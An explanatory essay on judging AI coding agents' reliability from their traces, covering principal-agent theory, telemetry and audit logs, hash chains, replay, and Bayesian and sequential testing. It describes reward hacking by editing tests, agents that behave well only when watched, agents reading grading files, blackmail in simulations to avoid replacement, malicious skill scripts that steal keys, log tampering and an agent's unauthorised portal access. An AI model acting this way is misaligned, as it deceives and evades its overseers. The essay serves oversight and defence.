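# Inferring how reliable an agent is from its commits, tool calls and logs

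## What a supervisor can and cannot see

An AI coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and change code through surrounding software. The supervisor, whoever delegates work to the agent, must decide how far to trust it, usually from its record alone: finished code, logged actions, statements about the work and a history of past tasks. Economists have studied nearly the same problem between employers and workers and between buyers and sellers, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from their work.

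### One task, seen from outside

Suppose a company's billing program gets the total wrong on invoices dated 29 February, and one automated test fails because of it. The supervisor's only instruction to an agent is to fix the failing test and open a pull request. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, lists the steps the agent might take: it runs the tests, reads the error, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. In this example, the agent then saves the change, reports success and submits the result for review.

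A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the software on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. GitHub, a site where teams keep and discuss code, defines a commit as an individual change to a file or set of files, with a unique ID, a record of who made it and when, and usually a short message describing it. A commit's diff lists the lines it adds and removes. A pull request proposes changes to a project's collaborators, who can discuss them and either merge them into the main version or reject them. Many projects also use continuous integration, which builds and tests the software automatically after each commit.

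A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command. Each action is a tool call. The harness passes the result back to the model, which produces the next step. A session is one continuous run of this loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trajectory" or "transcript" for the complete record of a run, including its tool calls, results and reasoning. "Trace" is a broader term for any observable record, including commits and system logs.

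Assume for the moment that the trajectory is complete. The supervisor's view of the billing task then looks like this:

| Step | What the supervisor can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs the tests and reads the error | The command and its output | How the model interprets the error |
| Agent searches and reads files | Which files it opened, in what order | Whether it noticed the same fault elsewhere |
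| Agent edits the date calculation | The exact lines that changed | Which other fixes it considered, and why it chose this one |
| Agent runs the tests again | Pass or fail | Whether it stopped because the fault was gone or because the test passed |
| Agent commits and reports success | The diff, the commit message, the report | Whether the report leaves out something the agent found |
| Agent opens the pull request | The proposed change and the automated test results | How the code behaves on cases that no test covers |

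A supervisor may see less than this. One who reads only the pull request sees little beyond the last two rows. An agent can be in the same position. In Claude Code, the main agent can hand part of the work to a subagent, and it gets back a summary without the subagent's tool calls.

The agent can make the failing test pass in at least three ways. It can repair the date calculation, add a special case that returns the expected total for the tested invoice, or change the test so that it expects the wrong total. The last two are reward hacking, which means meeting the measured goal without doing the intended task. A competent reviewer would probably catch either one in a ten-line diff but might miss it in a change that touches forty files. The agent's report could read the same in all three cases.

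In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For code, tests narrow this gap between report and result. Anthropic warns in its glossary for Claude Code that without such a check, the agent alone decides when it has finished.

### Hidden type and hidden action

A supervisor usually wants to know both whether one invoice fix is sound and how the agent will act over the next fifty tasks. The second depends on the agent's behavioural type, a stable pattern in how it acts across situations. One can write a type as a set of probabilities, P(action | situation, type), which give how often an agent of that type takes each action in each kind of situation. The definition leaves out motive, so an agent that skips tests to save effort has the same type, in this respect, as one that skips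 them because of a flaw in its training.

A household hiring a painter cannot tell in advance whether the painter is someone who primes walls first. This is a hidden type, and economists call the problem it causes adverse selection. If the household is out while the painter works, it also cannot see whether the painter primed a particular wall, and the fresh paint will look the same either way for a year or two. Economists call this a hidden action, and the resulting problem is moral hazard.

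A team choosing between two coding agents does not know which one tends to special-case failing tests (hidden type). After picking one and receiving a long pull request, the team may not know whether the agent did so this time (hidden action). *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies this distinction to organisations that adopt a language model, with hidden characteristics before adoption and hidden actions after it. It also adopts two standard remedies for hidden characteristics. In screening, the organisation investigates the model, and in signalling, the agent's side volunteers information.

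A supervisor infers an agent's type mainly from its past actions, so anything that hides those actions also weakens the estimate of type.

### How far the economics carries over

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply both ideas to AI agents in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They call the supervisor the "principal", a term from economics, and it may be a person or another model. They argue that a principal-agent problem arises when the agent has information that the principal cannot easily obtain and the agent's goals may diverge from the principal's. The resulting agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one the system delivers.

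An agent has three sources of private information. The supervisor has generally not read the text in the agent's context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at once. The supervisor can at best read the model's parameters as numbers, and it is hard to work out from these what the model computes. The supervisor also sees only selected parts of the agent's reasoning, or none of it.

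Rauba and colleagues then sort scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, into the two economic categories. An agent that misbehaves now and hides it is a case of moral hazard. An agent that behaves well now to gain trust it means to use later is a case of adverse selection, because it manages the supervisor's beliefs about its type. They consider the existing labels for these cases, "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", unnecessary. Dropping the labels seems hasty, because adverse selection also covers a careless agent, which has a hidden type but conceals nothing. A large enough sample of work will reveal the careless agent's lapses, but it may not reveal those of an agent that puts on good behaviour.

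The mapping also fits poorly where the economics relies on a contract. An AI agent signs none, and Rauba and colleagues concede that the notion is ill-defined here. They suggest treating public deployment as the moment of contracting. For someone using an already released model, the moment of delegation is probably a more useful dividing line. Type is then what the supervisor does not know when assigning the billing task, and action is what happens in the session. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) treat the reward function, the score that a designer gives a system to pursue, as the counterpart of the contract. They argue that reward functions go wrong in a similar way to contracts between people, which are incomplete, and that the reasons are deeper than poor engineering.

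The missing wage matters more, because the classic remedy relies on pay. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a goldmine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. Each find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger one from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes effort worthwhile to the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. It is unclear what the same bonus would change for a coding agent.

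Economists have tried two ways around this. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) assumes that an agent maximises the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, and acknowledges that this partly conflates agents with their providers. Providers do have reason to save on computing, and training might give agents the same motive, but this is conjecture. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an agent divides a capacity A between useful work a and an unauthorised task b, so that A = a + b, and values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score that it earns from b. Such an agent might use computing capacity to pass evaluations without delivering the intended software. This fits the billing example better, but the model assumes that the agent values the proxy score, and evidence for that has to come from observing agents.

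Whether agents have lasting interests is an open question. A new Claude Code session keeps saved notes and project instructions but not earlier conversations, so there is no obvious counterpart to an employee's worry about next year's job. Rauba and colleagues think that goals such as self-preservation can supply a motive. They cite simulations designed to create a conflict, in which models from every developer in the study resorted, in at least some cases, to acts such as blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The results make such behaviour a real possibility, but they give little idea of how often an agent fixing an invoice has anything at stake. Rauba and colleagues add that developers train agents to optimise objectives, so it is more natural to assume that an agent is a rational maximiser than that a person is. But optimisation during training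 does not guarantee that the trained model itself pursues an objective.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, objects that incentive design addresses the wrong problem. An executive may put personal interests ahead of the shareholders', but the trouble with AI agents is often competence. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, concluded that one cannot infer much about AI catastrophe scenarios from the economic models, because they describe different situations and are brittle. They thought new models built for AI could be informative.

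Nearly all of this counts against the part of the theory about incentives. The part about information doesn't assume a contract, wage or ambition, because a supervisor can be ignorant of an agent's type and actions even if the agent wants nothing. So we can safely use the terms "hidden type" and "hidden action" for AI agents, but a claim that an agent exploits the supervisor's ignorance needs separate evidence.

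### What counts as the agent

The model alone is too small a unit to assign a type to. Anthropic writes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, goes further and locates agency in the coupling between a model and its environment. The boundaries of the harness are not settled. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it by its functions, which include controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it may stop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) divides the layer around the model into eight components and reviews evidence that varying this layer changes what the same model can do.

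Anthropic's guide gives examples of how easily a supervisor can blame or credit the wrong part of an agent. Claude may add a co-author line to a commit without the user asking for one, because the harness inserted that instruction into the conversation. When a long session fills the context window, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on. A supervisor who wrote "do not touch the tax module" at the start and finds it changed three hours later could easily blame carelessness when the summary had left out the instruction.

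An agent's record also depends on its permissions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands, so a clean record partly reflects the decisions of the person who answered. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode by default, whereas earlier versions did this only on certain subscription plans. For some users, the update therefore changed the system they were judging even though the model stayed the same.

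A supervisor's judgement of reliability applies to a whole configuration of model weights, harness, instructions and permissions. A good record under one configuration is weaker evidence about another, and how much weaker depends on what changed.

No configuration lets a supervisor see everything, even when the model writes out a chain of thought before it acts. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the company's current models return no thinking text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that the raw reasoning is also hidden, though developers can request a summary and see how many tokens (small units of text) the reasoning used.

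Full access to the raw text would help, but it would not expose the agent's internal state. Rauba and colleagues cite findings that a chain of thought may not faithfully reflect the process that produced the answer, and techniques that move reasoning from words into the model's internal numerical states. If the agent special-cases the invoice and its reasoning reads "handle the leap-day edge case", that explanation is another of the agent's outputs, and the supervisor has to weigh it against the diff.

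Reading also takes time, and if checking takes longer than the task itself, there is much less reason to delegate. In January 2026, Rauba and colleagues wrote that models could complete tasks alone that take a human about five hours, up from about thirty minutes a year earlier, and the figure has grown since. Better technology might let supervisors observe more, but it is unlikely to eliminate the time and effort that monitoring takes. Rauba and colleagues go further and argue that if observing everything took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate at all, which is an overstatement because people also delegate to agents that are simply faster.

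### Three example types

Three simplified types are enough for most of the examples that follow.

A reliable agent given the billing task finds the faulty calculation, fixes it, runs the whole test suite, and reports what it did and anything it left undone. It sometimes makes mistakes, but it works the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

A careless agent edits the first plausible line, runs only the test that was failing and reports success. The fix is often fine, but the agent lapses frequently, and at about the same rate whether or not anyone is watching.

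An agent that behaves well only when watched acts like the reliable agent as long as its context suggests that someone is checking. Otherwise, it takes shortcuts such as the special case for the tested invoice. An agent counts as watched here if it has reason to expect a check. If a supervisor opens the log a week later and the agent had no sign that this would happen, the session was unwatched.

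The reliable agent and the agent that behaves well only when watched have the same action probabilities in watched sessions, so a supervisor can't tell them apart from any number of those sessions. In unwatched sessions, the agent that behaves well only when watched may resemble the careless agent, since both skip tests and write overconfident reports. Real configurations are messier than these three types, and one that is reliable with dates may well be careless with passwords.

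## How the record is made and when it can be trusted

In practice, a supervisor works from several partial records, not the complete trajectory assumed in the table for the billing task. Different programs write these records at different levels of detail, and the agent may be able to change some of them.

### Five records of one command

Suppose that during the billing session the agent runs one command, a helper script called `check_invoices.sh` that came with the project. The script opens 400 old invoices, overwrites a file of expected totals and downloads tax rates from an outside server. Each of these records may hold some part of this:

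| Record | Who writes it | What it holds about the script | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | The model | Perhaps "checked the other invoices", perhaps nothing | The model, while writing it |
| Trajectory | The harness | The command and whatever the script printed | Anyone who can write to the session file, possibly including the agent |
| Telemetry | The harness, which sends events to a collector | By default, that a shell command ran, for how long, and whether it succeeded | Whoever controls the settings, and later whoever runs the collector |
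| Version-control history | Git, when someone commits | The new totals file, if the agent commits it | Anyone who can rewrite the branch |
| Operating-system log | The system's audit service and a network monitor | All 400 files, the overwritten file and the outside server | An administrator of the machine |

A model may leave a script out of its report to conceal it, or because the harness had dropped the script when summarizing a long session.

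The harness writes the trajectory as it carries out each tool call, so the model cannot run a command through the harness and keep it out of the file. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) describes the trajectory as holding only what the agent reports about itself. This is fair if "agent" includes the harness, but it makes the trajectory sound less trustworthy than it is, because the harness records the command regardless of what the model reports. The paper's other objection, that the smallest unit in a trajectory is one action, is harder to answer. The helper script takes up one entry, which includes nothing about the 400 files unless the script prints their names.

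Where the harness keeps the file also affects whether the agent can alter it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves its sessions in dated folders under the user's home directory, according to *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (2026). An agent with the user's full privileges could edit or delete them. By default, Codex probably can't, because the operating system enforces a sandbox that typically limits it to the current workspace, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. This protection is lost if the user disables the sandbox, for example to get a failing build to work.

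Telemetry events usually go to another machine, which makes them harder to alter afterwards, but they can contain very little detail. Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code lists what the harness sends when a shell command finishes: the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, the size of the input and output, and some identifiers. Claude Code includes the command itself only if someone turns on a setting, and even then it cuts individual values at 512 characters and the whole input at roughly 4,000. It also redacts the user's prompts and the model's replies unless someone opts in. On default settings, a supervisor could hardly tell from these events whether the agent had run the helper script or a harmless directory listing.

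Claude Code numbers its events, but the count restarts with the program and a resumed session can repeat numbers, so a repeated number is not a sign of tampering. Some organisations use a small program to supply the login details for the collector. If that program fails, the collector receives nothing until it works again, so an hour without events may mean that the agent was idle or that the login was broken. A project's own settings file can also switch off a stream of events, unless a setting with higher priority prevents this. Coding agents mostly edit project files and could edit this one, so an organisation that relies on telemetry should set these options centrally, where they take priority over the project's settings.

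Git's history holds only what someone committed. It leaves out the data a script read, the servers it contacted, and any change the agent undid before committing. The author's name on a commit is weak evidence of who did the work, because Git copies it from a setting that the user, or an agent working as the user, can change. A cryptographic signature is better evidence because it shows that the signer had access to a particular key, but an agent working in a developer's account may have access to the developer's key too. When detailed telemetry is on, Claude Code reports the ID of a commit that its shell tool makes, so a reviewer can at least match the commit to a session.

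The operating-system log is the most detailed because a program normally has to make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or contact a server. Linux can log each call along with the process that made it. However, the log contains little information about why a program acted. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in the company's experience, ordinary security logs mostly cover what happened, and staff use the Codex logs to find the original request and the approvals that might explain it.

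### Recording from outside the agent

AgentSpy records an agent's activity at the operating-system layer. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer that starts from the same state every time, and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it launches. It leaves out very frequent calls that name no file, program or server, such as requests for memory. It then summarizes the run from the remaining records, listing each command, file and server with a count of how often the agent used it.

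In one test task, an agent has to find fabricated references in a bibliography. The trajectory from one run contains one piece of code that looks up titles in Crossref, a registry of publications. The summary shows this code connected to Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles. Bühler and colleagues also built a malicious variant of the task, whose instructions tell the agent to run a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The trajectory shows one command that finished without an error, but the system calls show a program opening the user's private key, a file that proves the user's identity to other machines, and then connecting to an outside server. The script then ran the check the task required, so the result would have looked normal.

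To find out whether the summaries capture anything stable, the researchers took 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with "skills", folders of written guidance and helper files from developers. They ran each task three times with each of three models, always in the Codex harness. They then scored how similar two runs were in their commands, files and servers, and averaged the three scores. If p_a(r) is the share of run a's activity that went to resource r (say, the share of its connections that went to Crossref), the score for runs a and b is

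sim(a, b) = Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))

where the sums run over all resources of that kind. The score is 1 if the two runs used the same resources in the same proportions and 0 if they had none in common. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more alike than a set that mixed in runs of another task. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, the average similarity was 0.60 for unmixed sets and 0.30 for mixed ones.

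The test shows that the summaries aren't just noise, but it is fairly easy to pass. The second task was always the one whose guidance least resembled the first's, so the test is much easier than distinguishing a careful invoice fix from a sloppy one.

The second result matters more to a supervisor. SkillsBench grades each task with automated tests. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test, so the test results alone could not distinguish them. Two of the researchers independently read and labelled the summaries for these combinations, and their labels differed on only two of the 88. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations (18%). In 6 of these (7% of the 88), the agent had read the files that grade it. In 15 of the 88 (17%), the agent reached the result without some or all of the developers' guidance, and in two of those 15 it ran the benchmark's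 own scripted solution instead of working out the answer.

The percentages tend to overstate how common a behaviour is in a single run, because a combination counts if any one of its three runs had the behaviour. They also pool results from models that differed widely. The researchers flagged unrelated activity in 11 of 27 combinations for deepseek-v4-flash, 3 of 21 for glm-5.3-flash and 2 of 40 for gpt-5.6-terra, and all six cases of reading the grading files came from deepseek-v4-flash.

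Some of the labels also seem harsh. In one flagged run, the agent searched the web for suspicious titles after Crossref returned only approximate matches. That is a sensible way to check a reference, even if nobody asked for it. Ignoring the guidance isn't misconduct in itself, and in that same run one of the supplied scripts failed because it needed software that wasn't installed. Reading the grading files is harder to excuse, and in at least one case the agent read the tests before it wrote its solution. When the researchers couldn't work out what an agent was trying to do, they went back to the trajectory, so even here the outside record was not enough alone.

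AgentSpy also has fixed rules that raise an alert on a single system call, such as one that reads a private key or contacts a server not on the task's approved list. Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five attacks, each from a different category. In each attack, a skill told the agent to run a script containing the harmful commands. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. They used gpt-5.1-codex-max, which earlier research had found easy to attack.

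The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction, and AgentSpy caught 14 of those 18 attacks. It flagged every case of data theft, data destruction, denial of service and malware, but it missed all four backdoors. The backdoor script added a hostile server to the project's Git settings as a place to send code. The agent never sent anything there, so the attack stayed inside the permitted workspace and matched no rule. A custom rule could flag any new server in the Git settings, but someone would have to think of it before the attack.

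There were no false positives in the 32 runs where the agent carried out no attack. These runs cover only five tasks, and even if we treat them as independent, the false-positive rate could be as high as about 9% (at 95% confidence). An organisation with thousands of sessions a day would need a much tighter bound before using such alerts to page on-call staff.

The researchers tested AgentSpy with only one harness, and they assume that the operating system and the agent's own software are benign. The recorder runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent, and AgentSpy copies the logs out only after the run, so an agent that gained administrator rights could in principle tamper with them first. AgentSpy suits an organisation that wants to vet a skill in a disposable machine before using it, but it can't protect a developer's laptop because it lets attacks run to completion.

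Recording seems to add little running time. None of 12 comparisons between runs with and without the monitoring tools showed a significant difference, although ten runs per condition were enough to detect only a large one.

### Detecting a changed log

If someone can write to a log, they can usually edit it later. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and for a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Take three log entries from a bad version of the billing session:

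- m₁: the agent opened the failing test
- m₂: the agent changed the expected total in the test
- m₃: the agent ran the tests, and they passed

The logging program stores a fingerprint with each entry and feeds it into the next one. With H for the hash function and "+" for joining two texts together, it computes

h₁ = H(m₁)

h₂ = H(h₁ + m₂)

h₃ = H(h₂ + m₃)

Suppose someone changes m₂ to "the agent corrected the date calculation". A checker who recomputes the second fingerprint from h₁ and the new text gets a value that differs from the stored h₂, and so knows something is wrong. The forger can replace h₂ with the new value, but then the stored h₃ no longer fits, because the logging program computed it from the old h₂. So the forger recomputes h₃ as well. Recomputing the fingerprints takes a computer almost no time, even for a long log, and makes the whole chain consistent again.

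A hash chain therefore offers little protection if the agent can rewrite all of it. It becomes useful when someone keeps a copy of h₃ where the agent cannot write. The checker then recomputes the chain and compares its last fingerprint with the saved copy. The saved copy also has to be recent. If the last saved fingerprint is h₁, the agent can rewrite or delete the second and third entries, and the chain will still pass every check.

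A Git commit's ID is a hash that covers the project's files, the message and the previous commit's ID, so changing an old commit changes every later ID. Developers rewrite history like this for ordinary reasons, such as tidying up a branch, and only people who still have the old IDs can notice.

Copying the full entries to another machine is better than copying fingerprints, since it preserves the original text as well as revealing any change to it. *Codex CLI Rollout Files* suggests a scheduled job that synchronises the day's session files with cloud storage. However, an agent that can write to those files can edit them before the job next runs, and the job will then replace any earlier good copy with the edited file unless the storage keeps old versions.

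Telemetry leaves less time to alter the record because events are sent while the session is still running. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the security team at Elastic, a software company, sends events from employees' machines through a gateway into a central store. OpenAI's *Governance* describes an interface that lets organisations export detailed Codex activity logs for audits and investigations.

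None of this makes the entries true or complete. If the harness never logged the 400 invoices, a hash chain will protect a log that omits them.

### Replaying a session

A supervisor can also test a trajectory by running it again. A trajectory is execution-reproducible if replaying the recorded file edits, starting from the commit before the session, produces exactly the files that the agent committed, and if rerunning the recorded shell commands in the same directory produces the same output, byte for byte.

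If a developer fixed the date calculation by hand and credited the agent, replaying the agent's edits would not produce the committed file, and the first condition would fail. It would also fail if the agent had committed the totals file that the helper script overwrote. The script made that change from inside a shell command, so replaying only the agent's direct file edits would leave the old totals in place. In both cases, the supervisor can see from the mismatch which file to ask about.

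The second condition often fails for innocent reasons. Many test programs print how long they took, which is enough to break a byte-for-byte match, and the tax rates on the outside server may have changed since yesterday. Such a failure shows that the session depended on something missing from the trajectory, but it is hardly evidence of dishonesty.

A successful replay shows that the recorded steps can produce the commit, but not that the agent took them. Someone could have written a tidier trajectory afterwards, without the wrong turns, that leads to the same files and output. It is safer to run the replay on an isolated machine, because repeating a command that uploads a private key will upload it again.

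### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but they do not apply yet. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

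An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

These rules probably don't cover an agent that fixes invoice code, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use and does not list general programming. They may well cover a company that builds a recruitment tool around the same agent. If they do, the company would need to check its retention settings, since Claude Code, for example, deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default. Article 12 does not require hash chains or storage that the agent cannot access, so a company could comply with a log that is easy to alter.

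### Logs that nobody reads

Even a complete and well-protected log is useless until someone reads it. In 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the access to the early morning of 19 June. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the prime minister's date of 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past runs. It emailed the responsible government agency on 10 September.

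OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the incident and at least another 29 to tell the government. It evidently had usable records all along, since its review found the incident in them. But the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", too many for anyone to read. If the only record had been a local transcript with a 30-day limit, it could have been deleted more than three weeks before anyone looked.

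Much smaller operations have this problem too. A team that runs 500 agent sessions a day would need more than 80 hours to read each day's logs at ten minutes per log. Most teams will have to let software do the first pass. OpenAI, for example, has a model examine Codex logs after a security alert before its staff review the case.

How soon the software can report a violation depends on the kind of rule it is checking. Bühler and colleagues distinguish between prohibitions, such as "never read a private key", and obligations, such as "follow the guidance supplied with the task". A program that watches system calls can detect a breach of a prohibition as it happens, but it must wait until the session ends to establish that the agent failed to meet an obligation, such as running the full test suite on the billing fix.

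## Turning a record into an estimate of reliability

A person or a program reads the logs and reduces each session to a few observations, such as whether the agent edited a test that nobody had asked it to touch. Such an edit is a suspect event, and a task without one is clean. The supervisor must then decide how much a run of clean tasks, or a single suspect event, should change their opinion of the agent. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the supervisor can specify how often each type of agent produces each observation.

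### Updating over types

One can write the probability that an agent is of type T and leaves evidence E in two ways:

P(T | E) × P(E) = P(E | T) × P(T)

Writing this out for two types and dividing one equation by the other removes P(E) and leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one type divided by its probability under the other.

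Suppose a suspect event occurs in 2% of a reliable agent's tasks and 20% of a careless agent's, including events flagged by mistake and excluding those missed. A clean task then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.80 = 1.225 in favour of the agent being reliable, and a suspect event gives a ratio of 0.20/0.02 = 10 in favour of it being careless. It takes about 11 clean tasks to offset one suspect event.

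The supervisor starts out 90% sure that the agent is reliable, with 9% on careless and 1% on an agent that behaves well only when watched. The odds of reliable against careless are 10 to 1. Twenty clean tasks multiply them by 1.225²⁰, which is about 58, so they become roughly 580 to 1. If the agent had reason to expect a check on all 20 tasks, the full calculation is:

| Type | Probability before | Chance of 20 clean watched tasks | Product | Probability after |
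|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 0.668 | 0.601 | 98.7% |
| Careless | 9% | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Well-behaved only when watched | 1% | 0.668 | 0.007 | 1.1% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the three. In these sessions, the likelihood ratio between the reliable agent and the one that behaves well only when watched is exactly 1, so the odds stay at 90 to 1 in favor of reliable. The probability of the agent that behaves well only when watched rises slightly because the careless type becomes less likely, but it can't exceed 1/91, or about 1.1%, however many watched tasks are added. The initial 1% was a guess, and a supervisor who had started at 10% would end up at about 11%.

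Every other method in this section has the same limit. More watched tasks only sharpen the estimate of how the agent behaves when watched. Twelve clean tasks that the agent believed were unwatched would cut the 1.1% to about 0.1%, but supervisors can rarely be sure what an agent believed. If one in ten sessions was unwatched and the supervisor doesn't know which, this type's overall rate of suspect events is 3.8%, close to the reliable agent's, so it takes about 124 clean tasks to shift the odds tenfold.

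### Estimating a failure rate

Real agents don't come in three kinds, and a supervisor may prefer to estimate the failure rate p directly. The usual tool is the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate with two numbers, a and b. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret these as equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b trials. After r failures in n further tasks, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r), and the estimated chance that the next task fails is

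(a + r) / (a + b + n)

Setting a = b = 1 treats every failure rate as equally plausible at the start, and 20 tasks without a failure then give an estimated failure rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. The updated distribution over failure rates also gives the probability of any number of failures in the next fifty tasks, using the beta-binomial distribution.

After 20 clean tasks, the raw failure rate is zero, which is too optimistic for most agents. The smoothed estimate is 4.5%. The raw rate is more accurate when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1 and the prior fits badly. For an agent that fails once in a thousand tasks, zero is much nearer the truth than 4.5%. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) uses the smoothed estimate to manage an agent's skills while the model stays frozen. It keeps a separate count for each skill in each kind of situation, and retires a skill once its failures, including those built into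 the prior, reach four and its estimated success rate is below 45%.

Neither estimate shows how much evidence it is based on. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) proposes reporting the probability that the success rate exceeds a required level, which can differ between two controllers with perfect records if one has been tested more. If a supervisor requires 95% success and starts from a = b = 1, that probability is 66% after 20 tasks without a failure and 99.4% after 100.

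A simpler bound needs no prior. If an agent fails at rate p and its tasks are independent, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on an agent's failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence, because an agent with a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. After only 20 tasks, the bound is about 14%. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, which might be the standard for deleting customer data, a supervisor would need 30,000 tasks without a failure. Doctors use the rule too, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to apply it before they assume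 a technique is safe because it has caused no complications so far.

Winkler and colleagues object that the rule of three leaves out what people already know. In their main example, an old contrast dye causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. A prior centred on the old dye's risk lowers the bound to 0.11%. They also show that a supposedly neutral prior doesn't avoid the problem, because after zero failures such priors give upper bounds anywhere from 1.8% to nearly zero.

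I would be careful about importing this argument to coding agents.

The old dye is a reasonable guide to the new one, but a developer's benchmark score may come from tasks quite unlike invoice fixes. A supervisor who adopts a very favourable prior has assumed most of the conclusion before the agent starts its first task.

Their second point carries over better. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first child to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate puts her chance of having the disorder below 2%, while using the average of their distribution for that rate puts it at 5.3%. The bound overstates the likely false-positive rate and so understates her chance of having the disorder. A supervisor who uses a failure rate in a further calculation should likewise use the average and keep the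 bound for worst cases.

### Deciding when to stop testing

A supervisor trying out a new agent would rather not run 300 tasks if a dozen could settle the matter. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a method that updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and stops as soon as it is extreme enough. Let Λ be the probability of the record so far under careless divided by its probability under reliable. Let α be the tolerated chance of rejecting a reliable agent, here 5%, and β the tolerated chance of accepting a careless one, here 10%. The rule is:

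- accept the agent once Λ ≤ β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105
- reject the agent once Λ ≥ (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18
- otherwise, assign another task

The boundaries follow from the error rates. Any record that leads to rejection is at least 18 times as probable if the agent is careless as if it is reliable, so a test that rejects 90% of careless agents rejects at most 5% of reliable ones. The same reasoning gives the lower boundary.

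Λ starts at 1. Each clean task multiplies it by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.816, so 12 clean tasks bring it to 0.088, low enough to accept the agent. One suspect event multiplies Λ by 10, which isn't enough to reject the agent. Two multiply it by 100, which is enough if both occur within the first ten tasks. An agent with one early suspect event can still be accepted, but it needs 23 clean tasks instead of 12.

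A test with a fixed number of tasks would need 18 for the same error rates, while the sequential test accepts 78% of reliable agents after 12. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The savings are larger when the rates are closer together. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the method to check whether an agent's pass rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, with the same error rates. It gives 109 trials for a fixed test, and averages for a sequential test of about 52 if the pass rate hasn't dropped and 34 if it has. The figure of 34 looks too low, because both averages are about 54 by Wald's standard approximation.

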